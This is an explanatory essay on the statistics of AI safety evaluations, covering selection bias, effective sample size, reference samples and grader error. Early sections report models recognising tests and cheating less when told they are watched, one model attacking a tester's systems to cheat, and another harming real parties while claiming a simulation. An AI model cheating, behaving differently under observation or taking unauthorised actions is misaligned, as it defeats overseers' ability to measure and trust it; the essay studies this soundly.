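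The method may flag a valid item because it tests something different from the rest. If every model passes an item, the method has no variation to correlate, so it can't reveal that the item could never produce a failure. Truong and colleagues add that grading faults take more work to find than bad questions, because reviewers also have to read the models' answers.

A broken test item can still reveal a real failure. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The item was worthless as a measure of hacking ability, but it was evidence that the model will try to cheat in at least one situation.

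### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a different kind of error. The grader may record the model's behaviour in the test accurately, but the model may behave differently in real use.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In tests that AISI describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though considering this does not mean it was sure. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. But GPT-5.2, an older model, hardly ever mentioned testing in its reasoning during real or replayed conversations, which suggests that such thoughts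 are not a habit of all models in all settings.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its written output. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

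cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't use the 43% to adjust any failure rate. The score also comes from a judge model, so it has grading errors of its own.

Counting how often models mention being tested is easier but less reliable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words, so a search of its written reasoning would miss some cases.

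### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct test of whether a model behaves differently under evaluation is to keep the situation the same and change only what the model is told about it. peralice ran a task that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model.

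The results cover only one task, and peralice, who calls them very tentative, tested only the most telling of the prompt changes from an earlier post. The added line may also have hinted that the model should behave well, which is not quite the same as the model noticing a test by itself. But the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, in which case 34% could understate how often it would cheat if it suspected nothing.

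If the 7% and 34% figures did describe how often a model cheats when it does and doesn't recognise a test, a suite could greatly understate cheating. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and never suspects it is being tested in real use. The suite would report a cheating rate of 9.7% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%), when the rate in real use is 34%. By the earlier formula, the suite would estimate the real rate only about as accurately as four random tasks from real use, however many tests it contained.

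Other results point to a smaller effect. Anthropic could largely distinguish tests from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, but found that the model's awareness of being tested had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". Fable 5.1 also showed only a small change in peralice's test. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't establish that a suite understates the failure rate. The size of the effect has to be measured in a separate experiment on each model.

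A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.

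Mythos 5 also frequently made such attacks in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A belief that it was in a simulation where nobody could get hurt therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Rerunning the same scenarios thousands of times would measure the improvement more precisely but wouldn't settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce the same low failure rate in the test.

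More prompts from the same generator tend to carry the same clues that they are tests. For example, a simulated tool that returns inconsistent data can reveal that every scenario using it is a test. Drawing prompts at random from real use removes some clues, such as exam-style wording, but leaves those in the test environment. If testers ran a random sample of real coding tasks with crude imitations of the original tools, the sample would have no selection bias, but the model might still recognise every task as a test.

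## How to estimate what a suite is worth and detect selection bias

As Meng points out, nobody can estimate the data defect correlation from the sample alone, and the same is true of the representation ratio, *k*. Resampling a suite or adding more prompts from the same generator will not reveal the bias, because every version shares it. Kawano and colleagues add that correcting for the bias requires a model of how the items were selected, which rests on assumptions that nobody can test using the graded items.

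The missing information has to come from outside the suite, and the best source is a small, carefully graded reference sample. Testers who can't get one can use several indirect checks, which can reveal some kinds of bias but can't rule bias out.

### Checking a suite against a reference sample

Suppose a developer runs 200,000 prompts on a new chatbot model and records 200 failures, a rate of 0.1%. Before seeing any results, the testers should have written down the target population, because each choice in defining it can change the true failure rate. They might have chosen all conversations on the consumer site in the first month, with the site's system prompt in place, and counted each conversation as one unit however many replies it contained.

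Next, they count clusters. If the suite has 2,000 seeds with 100 variants each, and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7. The suite then gives as much information as about 6,500 independent prompts. Accounting for this widens the 95% interval from 0.09%–0.11% to about 0.02%–0.18%.

The third step is to draw the reference sample. Before release, the closest substitute for conversations with the new model is a replay of recent conversations, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. Every conversation in the population must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected, which rules out a collection of complaints or flagged conversations, however large. Random sampling of live traffic is practical on a large scale. Kawano and colleagues cite Pinterest, which uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules.

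Suppose the testers draw 2,000 conversations, grade them by hand using the suite's definition of a failure, and find 10 failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.24% to 0.92%. This interval assumes one outcome per conversation. If the testers grade several replies in each conversation, the replies are not independent, and the testers should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole conversations, as *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) does for conversations with four chatbots. This method does not account for any similarity between conversations with the same user.

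The two rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the true rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 2,000 would contain two failures on average, and only about one sample in 20,000 would contain 10 or more. Even if the true rate were 0.18%, the top of the suite's wider interval, the chance of 10 or more failures would be about 0.4%.

The testers can now estimate *k* as 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The suite's effective size is the variance of the outcome divided by the squared gap:

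0.005 × 0.995 / 0.004² ≈ 310

Finally, they carry the reference sample's uncertainty through the calculation by repeating it at both ends of the interval:

| True failure rate | *k* | Gap (points) | Number of random prompts the suite is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.42 | 0.14 | about 1,200 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 310 |
| 0.92% | 0.11 | 0.82 | about 140 |

The 2,000 conversations used to check the suite therefore give a better estimate of the failure rate than the suite's 200,000 prompts. The rate to report is 0.5%, with an interval of 0.24% to 0.92%.

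The table treats the suite's rate as exact, but this makes little difference here. Allowing for the repeated seeds only lowers the middle figure from 311 to 308. The reference sample's random error matters more, because it is part of the observed gap and tends to make the bias look larger than it is. Subtracting that sample's variance from the squared gap raises the estimate to about 370, well within the range.

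Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 10 failures. With 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, the range would narrow to between about 230 and 430. A small reference sample can also expose a bad suite much more easily than it can confirm a good one. If the testers had found two failures in 2,000, the two rates would have matched exactly, but the interval for the true rate would have run from 0.01% to 0.36%, and the suite could still have been worth as few as 160 random prompts.

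If people grade the reference sample and a model grades the suite, the gap also includes the model's grading errors. The effective size is still correct, but *k* no longer measures selection alone. Testers can separate the effect of selection from that of grading errors by having people regrade part of the suite.

Testers can also read the 10 failures one by one to find out what the suite is missing. If eight of them come from long conversations and the suite has hardly any of those, the testers know to add more. Dividing the next model's score by 0.2 instead would be unreliable, because *k* varies between models.

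### Getting more from a small reference sample

For rare failures, a simple random sample spends most of the graders' time on harmless conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose there are a million conversations, 0.5% of which contain a failure, and a classifier marks 2% of them as risky. Suppose also that these risky conversations contain 80% of the failures. The testers grade 400 risky conversations and 1,600 of the others, each group chosen at random, and calculate

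failure rate = 0.02 × (rate among risky) + 0.98 × (rate among others)

The standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for a simple random sample of 2,000. The 2,000 grades therefore give about the same precision as 6,400 grades from a simple random sample. Unlike a collection of flagged conversations, this is still a random sample with known probabilities, because the testers set the sampling rate in both groups.

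The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on a few failures. Each conversation from the larger group represents about 612 others, and the 1,600 that the testers grade will contain only one or two failures on average. Adding or removing one failure changes the estimated rate by 0.06 percentage points. If the classifier is poor at detecting a certain kind of failure, the estimate is still right on average but less precise.

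Testers often want a separate rate for each type of conversation, which leaves very few grades per type. The method that Kawano and colleagues propose combines each type's own estimate with a prediction based on all the types. The weight on its own estimate is

*γ* = σ² / (σ² + *d*)

where *d* is the variance of that estimate and σ² measures how much the types really differ from the prediction. A type with many grades mostly keeps its own estimate, while one with few moves towards the prediction. The team tested the method on a benchmark and on human-graded conversations with AI agents. In both, it was more accurate than using each type's grades alone, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But it assumes that the random errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a type with only one or two failures.

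### Comparing the prompts themselves

Developers who have real conversations but lack the time or permission to grade them can train a classifier to tell suite prompts from real ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the two sets are similar, at least in the features it uses.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026) applies this check to a Korean test of web browsing with 300 verified questions and 100 synthetic ones. Given one question of each kind, a classifier that saw only the text would pick out the synthetic one about 89% of the time. Much of the difference arose because the synthetic questions were longer and covered a different mix of categories. Testers can correct the length and the mix, so the check is useful for diagnosis.

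Generated conversations usually fail such a check. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish real users' behaviour from that of 20 models imitating them, with between about 95% and 99.6% accuracy. The simulated users are therefore unrealistic, but the difference may not affect the failure rate. For example, real users might make more typing errors, which would make them much easier to distinguish but might have no effect on safety.

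The classifier can also provide weights for correcting the suite's results. In the method that Kawano and colleagues review, each item's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the reference sample divided by the estimated probability that it came from the larger sample. The model in the earlier example fails in 5.5% of long conversations and 0.5% of short ones, and 10% of real conversations are long. If only 2% of a suite's conversations are long, the measured failure rate is 0.6%. Weighting would count each long conversation five times and each short one 0.92 times, which gives the correct rate of 1%. This works only if the suite includes some long conversations and they are as hard for the model as real ones.

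The most serious weakness of these comparisons is that two sets of prompts can look alike and still have very different failure rates. Suppose a suite matches real use perfectly, except that it omits 0.4% of conversations, in which the model always fails. The suite's failure rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.5%, as in the example above. Even the best possible classifier, given equal numbers of suite prompts and real ones, would be right only 50.2% of the time. The testers would conclude that the two sets were practically identical, although *k* is 0.2.

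Comparing prompts also cannot reveal faults in how the test runs, such as the software difference that probably led Williams and colleagues to underestimate calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

### Other checks without graded conversations

Testers can also compare suites that different teams built independently. If the same model fails 0.1% of the tests in one suite and 0.4% in another, the suites' values of *k* differ by a factor of four, so at least one suite is wrong by a factor of two or more. Disagreement is strong evidence of bias if the grading is the same and the difference is larger than chance would explain. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the suites are unbiased, because two teams that write short, direct requests in English may agree closely and both be wrong.

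Testers can also run the suite on a model known to have the problem. Kaur calls this a positive control and also wants testers to estimate how often the same procedure finds a failure in an acceptable model. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 90% of acceptable models but only 10% of unsafe ones, so a failure against a new model raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by the same factor. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure against the new model would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

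A positive control can show that a suite misses a known problem, but not how well the suite would detect an unknown one. A problem that developers planted may be easier to trigger than one that arose by accident. Kaur also warns that the result will overstate the procedure's power if the new model recognises the test and behaves differently.

Developers can use the errors in their past forecasts to judge how far off a new one might be. Meng recommends this for surveys, where past elections give a plausible range for the correlation in the next one. The best public record for prompts is from Williams and colleagues, who give 27 pairs of forecast and observed rates for forbidden content, across nine categories and three models. The forecast divided by the observed rate ranges from 0.25 to 1.7, with a median of 0.73, and 18 of the 27 forecasts were too low. If a new forecast by the same method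 is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, that range puts the real rate between about 12 and 80 per 100,000.

This range is less reliable than 27 cases would suggest, because the same nine categories appear three times. It also fails for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as calculator hacking, which was not among the nine and had a ratio of about 0.05. The record applies only to forecasts from replayed conversations, so a suite of invented prompts needs its own record, and few developers have published one.

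### Trying several values of *k*

When no check gives a good estimate of *k*, testers can still do a sensitivity analysis, calculating what the suite's result would mean under different values of *k*. The table does this for the suite of 200,000 prompts, assuming the developer will not release a model with a failure rate above 0.3%. The effective sizes account for both repetition and bias.

| Assumed *k* | Implied true failure rate | Number of random prompts the suite is worth | Below the 0.3% limit? |
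|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | about 100 | yes |
| 2 | 0.05% | about 1,200 | yes |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 6,500 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | about 1,700 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | about 310 | no |
| 0.1 | 1% | about 120 | no |

The conclusion changes when *k* is one third (0.1/0.3). The testers only need to decide whether failures could be more than three times as common in real use as in the suite, which doesn't require an exact value of *k*. They might reasonably rule this out for a suite of difficult prompts that has overstated the rate for several earlier models, but they have no grounds to do so for a new generator that has never been checked against real use. Allowing for random error makes the test stricter, because at the top of the suite's interval, 0.18%, the real-use rate exceeds the limit if *k* is below about 0.6.

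*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023) describes a more detailed version of this analysis from survey statistics. The method predicts the outcome from characteristics known for the whole population, then compares the average prediction in the sample with the average in the population. A test team could predict failures from a conversation's length, language and topic, then compare the average prediction in the suite with the average in ungraded real conversations. If the averages were 0.1% in the suite and 0.3% in real conversations, those characteristics alone would suggest a *k* of about one third.

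If the averages are close, the bias is probably small, but only if the characteristics predict failures well. The analyst therefore repeats the calculation under different assumptions about how far selection depends on the outcome. *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) translates those assumptions into the effect of the outcome on the chance of selection, which is easier to judge. For a suite, that effect is how much less likely the generator is to write a situation that causes a failure than a harmless one of the same length, language and topic. Nobody can estimate this from the suite, but people who know how the generator works may be able to say which values are plausible.

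### What developers would need to report

Outsiders can do few of these calculations unless developers publish the numbers that go into them. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which developers would complete for each model and kind of harm. The main ones are:

| What the developer reports | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The kind of harm, the test procedure and what counts as one trial | Tell which failure rate the result is about |
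| The exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of answers per prompt | Calculate the usual interval |
| The intra-cluster correlation and the effective size | Allow for repetition |
| How often the procedure finds failures in a model known to have them, and in an acceptable one | Judge how much a clean result is worth |
| The distance between the test prompts and each kind of real use | Look for signs of selection bias |
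| The strongest claim that the test design supports | Compare it with the claim the developer makes |

Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test. The template is weakest on selection bias, because a distance between sets of prompts can't be converted into a value of *k*. Adding the size of a reference sample and the number of failures in it would fix this without revealing anything about users' conversations.

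Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. The documents omitted how strongly outcomes were related, and they gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one harm rate. Some of the documents are now old, and Anthropic's recent system cards include margins of error.

Broader reviews from 2026, which cover AI evaluations in general and not only safety tests, also found large gaps in reporting. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), 39% of the documents reviewed gave separate scores for different groups of test items, and 13% stated how much effort the testers had put into drawing out the model's abilities. System cards disclosed the least, which the paper attributes to lack of space because each card covers dozens of evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compares 180 cases in which a developer and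 an outside group both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside groups reported 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers reported 0.0%. Of nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers can rarely compare two independent results.

With only summary figures, outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's calculations. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should release the result for every test item, and they have started a public collection of such data. With a grade and a seed label for each prompt, outsiders could estimate the intra-cluster correlation themselves and look for faulty items. Developers may train on the prompts if they are published, but outsiders need only the grades and seed labels to measure repetition.

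## When a small evaluation should be preferred to a large one

Testers with a rough idea of *k* can use it to choose between running more suite prompts and grading a small random sample. Under Meng's definition of effective size, a random sample gives a better estimate of the failure rate than the suite once it has more items than the suite's bias-adjusted effective size. Large suites are often better for finding new failures and comparing models.

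### The break-even size

The table shows how many random, correctly graded conversations would match the accuracy of a suite of unlimited size. A real suite also has random error, so matching it would take somewhat fewer conversations, or far fewer if the suite is repetitive.

| True failure rate | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 396 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 3,996 | 999 |
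| 0.01% | 999,900 | 39,996 | 9,999 |
| Average number of failures in a sample of that size | about 100 | about 4 | about 1 |

The break-even size grows tenfold when failures become ten times rarer. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the distance between *k* and 1, so beating a suite with a *k* of 0.9 takes 25 times as many conversations as beating one with a *k* of 0.5.

The last row gives a simpler version of the rule. A random sample is better if it would contain more than 1/(1 − *k*)² failures on average. Suppose testers can grade 2,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is 1%, they should expect 20 failures, and their sample is better than any suite whose *k* is below 0.78 or above 1.22. If the rate is 0.1%, they should expect two failures, and the sample is better only if *k* is below 0.29 or above 1.71.

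At a failure rate of 0.01%, the sample's estimate has a larger error on average than that of a suite that can't detect any failure. But the sample has an 82% chance of containing no failures, so neither method can measure the rate. Estimating the rate with a margin of error of about a fifth of its true value takes roughly 100 failures, which means 100,000 random conversations at a rate of 0.1% and a million at 0.01%.

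Cost matters too. Suppose that grading a conversation by hand costs $5 and running an automated prompt costs 2 cents. For $2,000, testers can grade a random sample of 400 conversations or run 100,000 automated prompts. With a true rate of 1% and a *k* of 0.5, the two options are about equally accurate. With a true rate of 0.1%, the random sample would need a budget of about $20,000 to be as accurate as the automated prompts.

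Testers who have both can average the two estimates, but Meng warns that small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their size suggests. In the earlier example, the suite of 200,000 prompts was about as accurate as a random sample of 310, and the reference sample had 2,000 conversations. The most accurate average gives the suite a weight of 310/2,310, or 13%, whereas pooling all the results would give it 99%. The 13% is uncertain because the testers estimated the suite's bias from only ten failures.

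### Random, stratified and hand-picked sets

The break-even rule assumes a random sample, but many small evaluations don't use one. A stratified sample, which takes more from some groups of conversations than from others, still counts as random because testers know each conversation's chance of selection and can correct for it. In a curated set, experts pick or write the items, so nobody knows how likely any situation was to be included.

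*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a content-safety system that uses machine learning to guide sampling, with unequal but known probabilities of selection. A language model labels the sampled items. The system then weights each item to correct for its chance of selection and estimates the share of what users saw that broke the rules. Because a labelling model's behaviour can drift, the operators have to keep checking its labels against human judgment.

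The system monitors Kish's effective sample size, which measures the precision lost to uneven weights. That number can be misleading on its own. The earlier stratified sample of 400 risky conversations and 1,600 others was as precise as a simple random sample of 6,400, because it concentrated the grading where most of the failures were. Kish's formula gives it an effective size of only about 1,660, which suggests that stratifying made the sample less precise.

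A curated set has its own selection bias and is too small to be very precise, so it is usually the worst of the three for estimating a rate. But a chemist reviewing the answers can tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, and a team with only 20 scenarios can spend days making each one realistic. Experts can also think of situations that nobody has listed.

Gaikwad argues that automation can't do this last job, because it searches for harms that someone has already listed. One precedent in the paper is security researcher Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud. Cryptographers had spent years checking the mathematics of such systems, but almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and exploited human procedures. Another is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers had calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people,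 and a 2020 study found that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Testing more light-skinned people would not have revealed the problem.

Gaikwad therefore recommends using automation to search a given list and people from other backgrounds to extend it. The precedents are persuasive evidence that a narrow list is dangerous, but Gaikwad's own experiment supports only the recommendation about automation. It used machine translation and an automated grader, so software could do the rest once somebody had thought of testing other languages. Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do, but the experiment did not make that comparison.

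### What one expert campaign is worth

Kaur's comparison between one expert campaign and about 4,400 clean prompts comes from a short formula. If a campaign would succeed against a share *q*₁ of unsafe models and a share *q*₀ of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model provides

evidence that the model is acceptable = log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits

where each bit doubles the odds. With a *q*₁ of 0.9 and a *q*₀ of 0.1, that is 3.17 bits, the ninefold increase in the earlier example. Two independent campaigns that both fail raise the odds by a factor of 81.

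The figure of 4,400 clean prompts depends entirely on the assumed inputs, including failure rates of 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the acceptable one. If both rates were ten times higher, about 440 clean prompts would provide as much evidence as the campaign, and if both were ten times lower, it would take about 44,000. Kaur chose the campaign's values of 0.9 for *q*₁ and 0.1 for *q*₀ to illustrate the formula, not from measurements of any real campaign. Five campaigns with a *q*₁ of 0.9 and a *q*₀ of 0.85 together provide only 2.92 bits, less than one campaign with Kaur's values.

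To measure *q*₁ and *q*₀, a team needs reference models known to be unsafe or acceptable. Suppose it tries its procedure on ten of each and succeeds against nine of the unsafe models and one of the acceptable ones. The 95% intervals are about 55% to 99.7% for *q*₁ and 0.3% to 45% for *q*₀. Across these intervals, a failed campaign could raise the odds that the tested model is acceptable by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 400. With 100 models of each kind and the same success rates, the range would be about 5 to 19. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability, but almost none report how often their procedures detect it.

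A well-measured campaign helps testers decide between two descriptions of a model but doesn't give them a failure rate. Choosing between the descriptions may be all that a release decision requires.

### What large suites do better

Large suites are good at finding failures nobody has thought of, as long as the generator sometimes produces a situation that triggers them. If one in 50,000 generated scenarios exposes a new kind of failure, a run of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including such a scenario, and a run of 100,000 has an 86% chance. Selection bias is harmless for this purpose, and even helpful if it makes situations in which the model fails more common.

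Large test suites also suit regression testing, in which developers rerun the same tests after every change to check whether anything has got worse, because detecting a small change takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. The same formula gives about 37,000 prompts per version for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Running identical prompts on both versions can reduce these numbers, but a set of 50 expert scenarios would still miss most changes of this size.

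Some harms are so rare that a small random sample will almost never contain one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may still occur thousands of times a day. A random sample of 2,000 conversations has a 0.2% chance of including it.

Rare harmful behaviour can also be reached without brute force. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies much more often. To correct for the alteration, it weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted ensemble method does not alter the model. It pauses generation partway through, groups the partial replies, and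 devotes more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

Both methods estimate how often a model responds badly to a given prompt. Neither measures how often people will send that prompt, so a biased collection of prompts still gives a biased rate. Importance sampling of this kind also requires access to the model's weights. The researchers could check it against ordinary sampling only on prompts where the model misbehaved fairly often, so the check is weaker evidence of its accuracy in the rarest cases.

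### When a suite can compare two models

A biased suite can compare models correctly if the bias is the same for both. For models A and B,

reported rate A / reported rate B = (*k*_A / *k*_B) × (true rate A / true rate B)

If the two values of *k* are equal, they cancel, and the suite gives the right ratio but the wrong difference in percentage points. If they are unequal, the suite ranks the models correctly only when the real difference is large enough to outweigh the mismatch. Reinhart and Tibshirani defended their vaccination survey with a similar argument about errors that cancel.

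The condition often does not hold for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. By the rates Williams and colleagues published, *k* for non-violent wrongdoing nearly doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. If the two models had failed equally often in real use, the suite would therefore have shown the newer one failing almost twice as often.

Chouldechova and colleagues find several ways the condition can fail for attack success rates, one of which is that the rates may measure different things. A published study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while the older one got a single reply per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature,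 with no attack, they got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different grader. If two developers allowed different numbers of attempts, the comparison between their models would be misleading in the same way.

The grader's error rates can also differ between models. In a constructed example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1. Two graders often marked its distinctive safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

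Some of the prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that a well-known study had classed as prohibited political activity. Answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers more of these requests isn't necessarily less safe.

Several studies from 2026 show how far rankings depend on such choices. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while four random rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, so the rankings may differ because a model can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. The result is therefore strong evidence against calling a model safer overall because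 of a single benchmark, though only weak evidence that any one benchmark is biased.

Rankings are steadier when only the grading changes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the grader's instructions and found an average rank correlation of 0.89. The safest and least safe models almost never moved, while those in the middle sometimes changed places. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found the same pattern among 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and grader, and one middle-ranked model moved across nine positions. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested small language models and found that rankings on three of four suites shifted substantially depending on how ambiguous replies were counted.

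These results support using a suite to tell very good models from very bad ones, but they give little support for using one to compare models of similar safety, which is the comparison developers and buyers most often need. The close match between the WildChat and Petri rankings is an encouraging exception, but those models also differed widely in age.

A small random subset of a suite can rank models better than its size suggests. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) separates out the error that all models share because the chosen items happen to be easier or harder than average. This shared error changes every score without changing the models' order. The rest of the error still varies from one draw to the next, which fits Yauney and colleagues' finding that very small subsets can't reliably rank similar models.

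### Combining a small sample with a large one

When graders are the bottleneck, testers don't have to choose between a few good grades and many poor ones. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, human grades alone leave too much random error, and a model's grades alone leave bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula behind the correction that testers apply to a model grader's average. Suppose a model grades a large random sample of *M* conversations, and people also grade a separate random sample of *n* that the model has graded. Write *g* for the model's grade and *h* for the human one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Then

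estimate = average of *g* in the large sample + average of (*h* − *g*) in the small sample

standard error = √( variance of (*h* − *g*) / *n* + variance of *g* / *M* )

Suppose the model flags 10.8% of 100,000 conversations. People grade another 1,000 and find 10 failures the model missed and 18 false alarms. The correction is (10 − 18)/1,000, or −0.8 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 10%. The 95% margin of error is ±1.1 points, compared with about ±1.9 from the 1,000 human grades alone. Without the model, it would take about 3,100 human grades to get the same margin.

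For a yes-or-no outcome, the method helps roughly when the model's grades differ from the human grades less often than the system fails. Here the grades differ on 2.8% of conversations and the failure rate is 10%. In the earlier example, the grades differed about 1% of the time and the failure rate was 0.1%, so adding the model's grades made the estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used the same approach, which they call the difference estimator.

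The correction works only if the model's mistakes in the small sample are typical of its mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the 1,000 conversations come from user complaints, and the model misses failures three times as often in those. People would then find 30 missed failures and 18 false alarms, and the estimate would be 12% ± 1.4 points, which excludes the true 10%. Grading 10,000 complaints would narrow the margin to about ±0.5 points around the same wrong value. Kawano and colleagues make this point about their biased sample of chatbot ratings. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) find in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the chance of getting a human grade depends on the outcome, every method they consider gives a biased estimate. Testers can still use a stratified sample, because they know each conversation's chance of selection and can weight its correction accordingly.

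The large sample must also come from the target population. If testers used a suite of invented prompts in the first half of the formula and a random sample of real conversations in the second, the difference between the two populations would bias the estimate. They can still use the suite to build a better predictor, for example by training a classifier on its results to recognise failures, then running the classifier on a large random sample of real conversations. The formula works with any predictor, however biased, as long as it was built without the human grades used for the correction. Song and colleagues show that using the same data to build the predictor and to correct it makes the intervals too narrow.

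### When offline tests can replace live trials

An offline test runs on stored or invented tasks, while a live trial, or A/B test, gives a random share of users the new version and compares them with the rest. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, argues that to decide whether it can skip the live trial, a company needs to know whether past changes like the one it is considering improved the outcome for users when they improved the test score. The test's accuracy on individual replies, Schultzberg argues, isn't enough to establish this.

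The resulting rule is to release the change, drop it, or run a live trial. In a worked example, a company is improving a customer-support agent and wants at most a 10% chance of releasing a change that fails to help customers. It can release a change that raises the test score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop one that lowers it by at least 3.02. About 14% of changes can be released and 6% dropped on this basis, so about 80% still need a live trial.

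More test items don't always help. Suppose a change truly improves quality by 2 points, but the model that grades the test is 3 percentage points worse at recognising good replies from the new version than from the old one. With the other values in Schultzberg's example, measured quality falls by 0.25 points. A larger test would only make the company more confident that the change was harmful.

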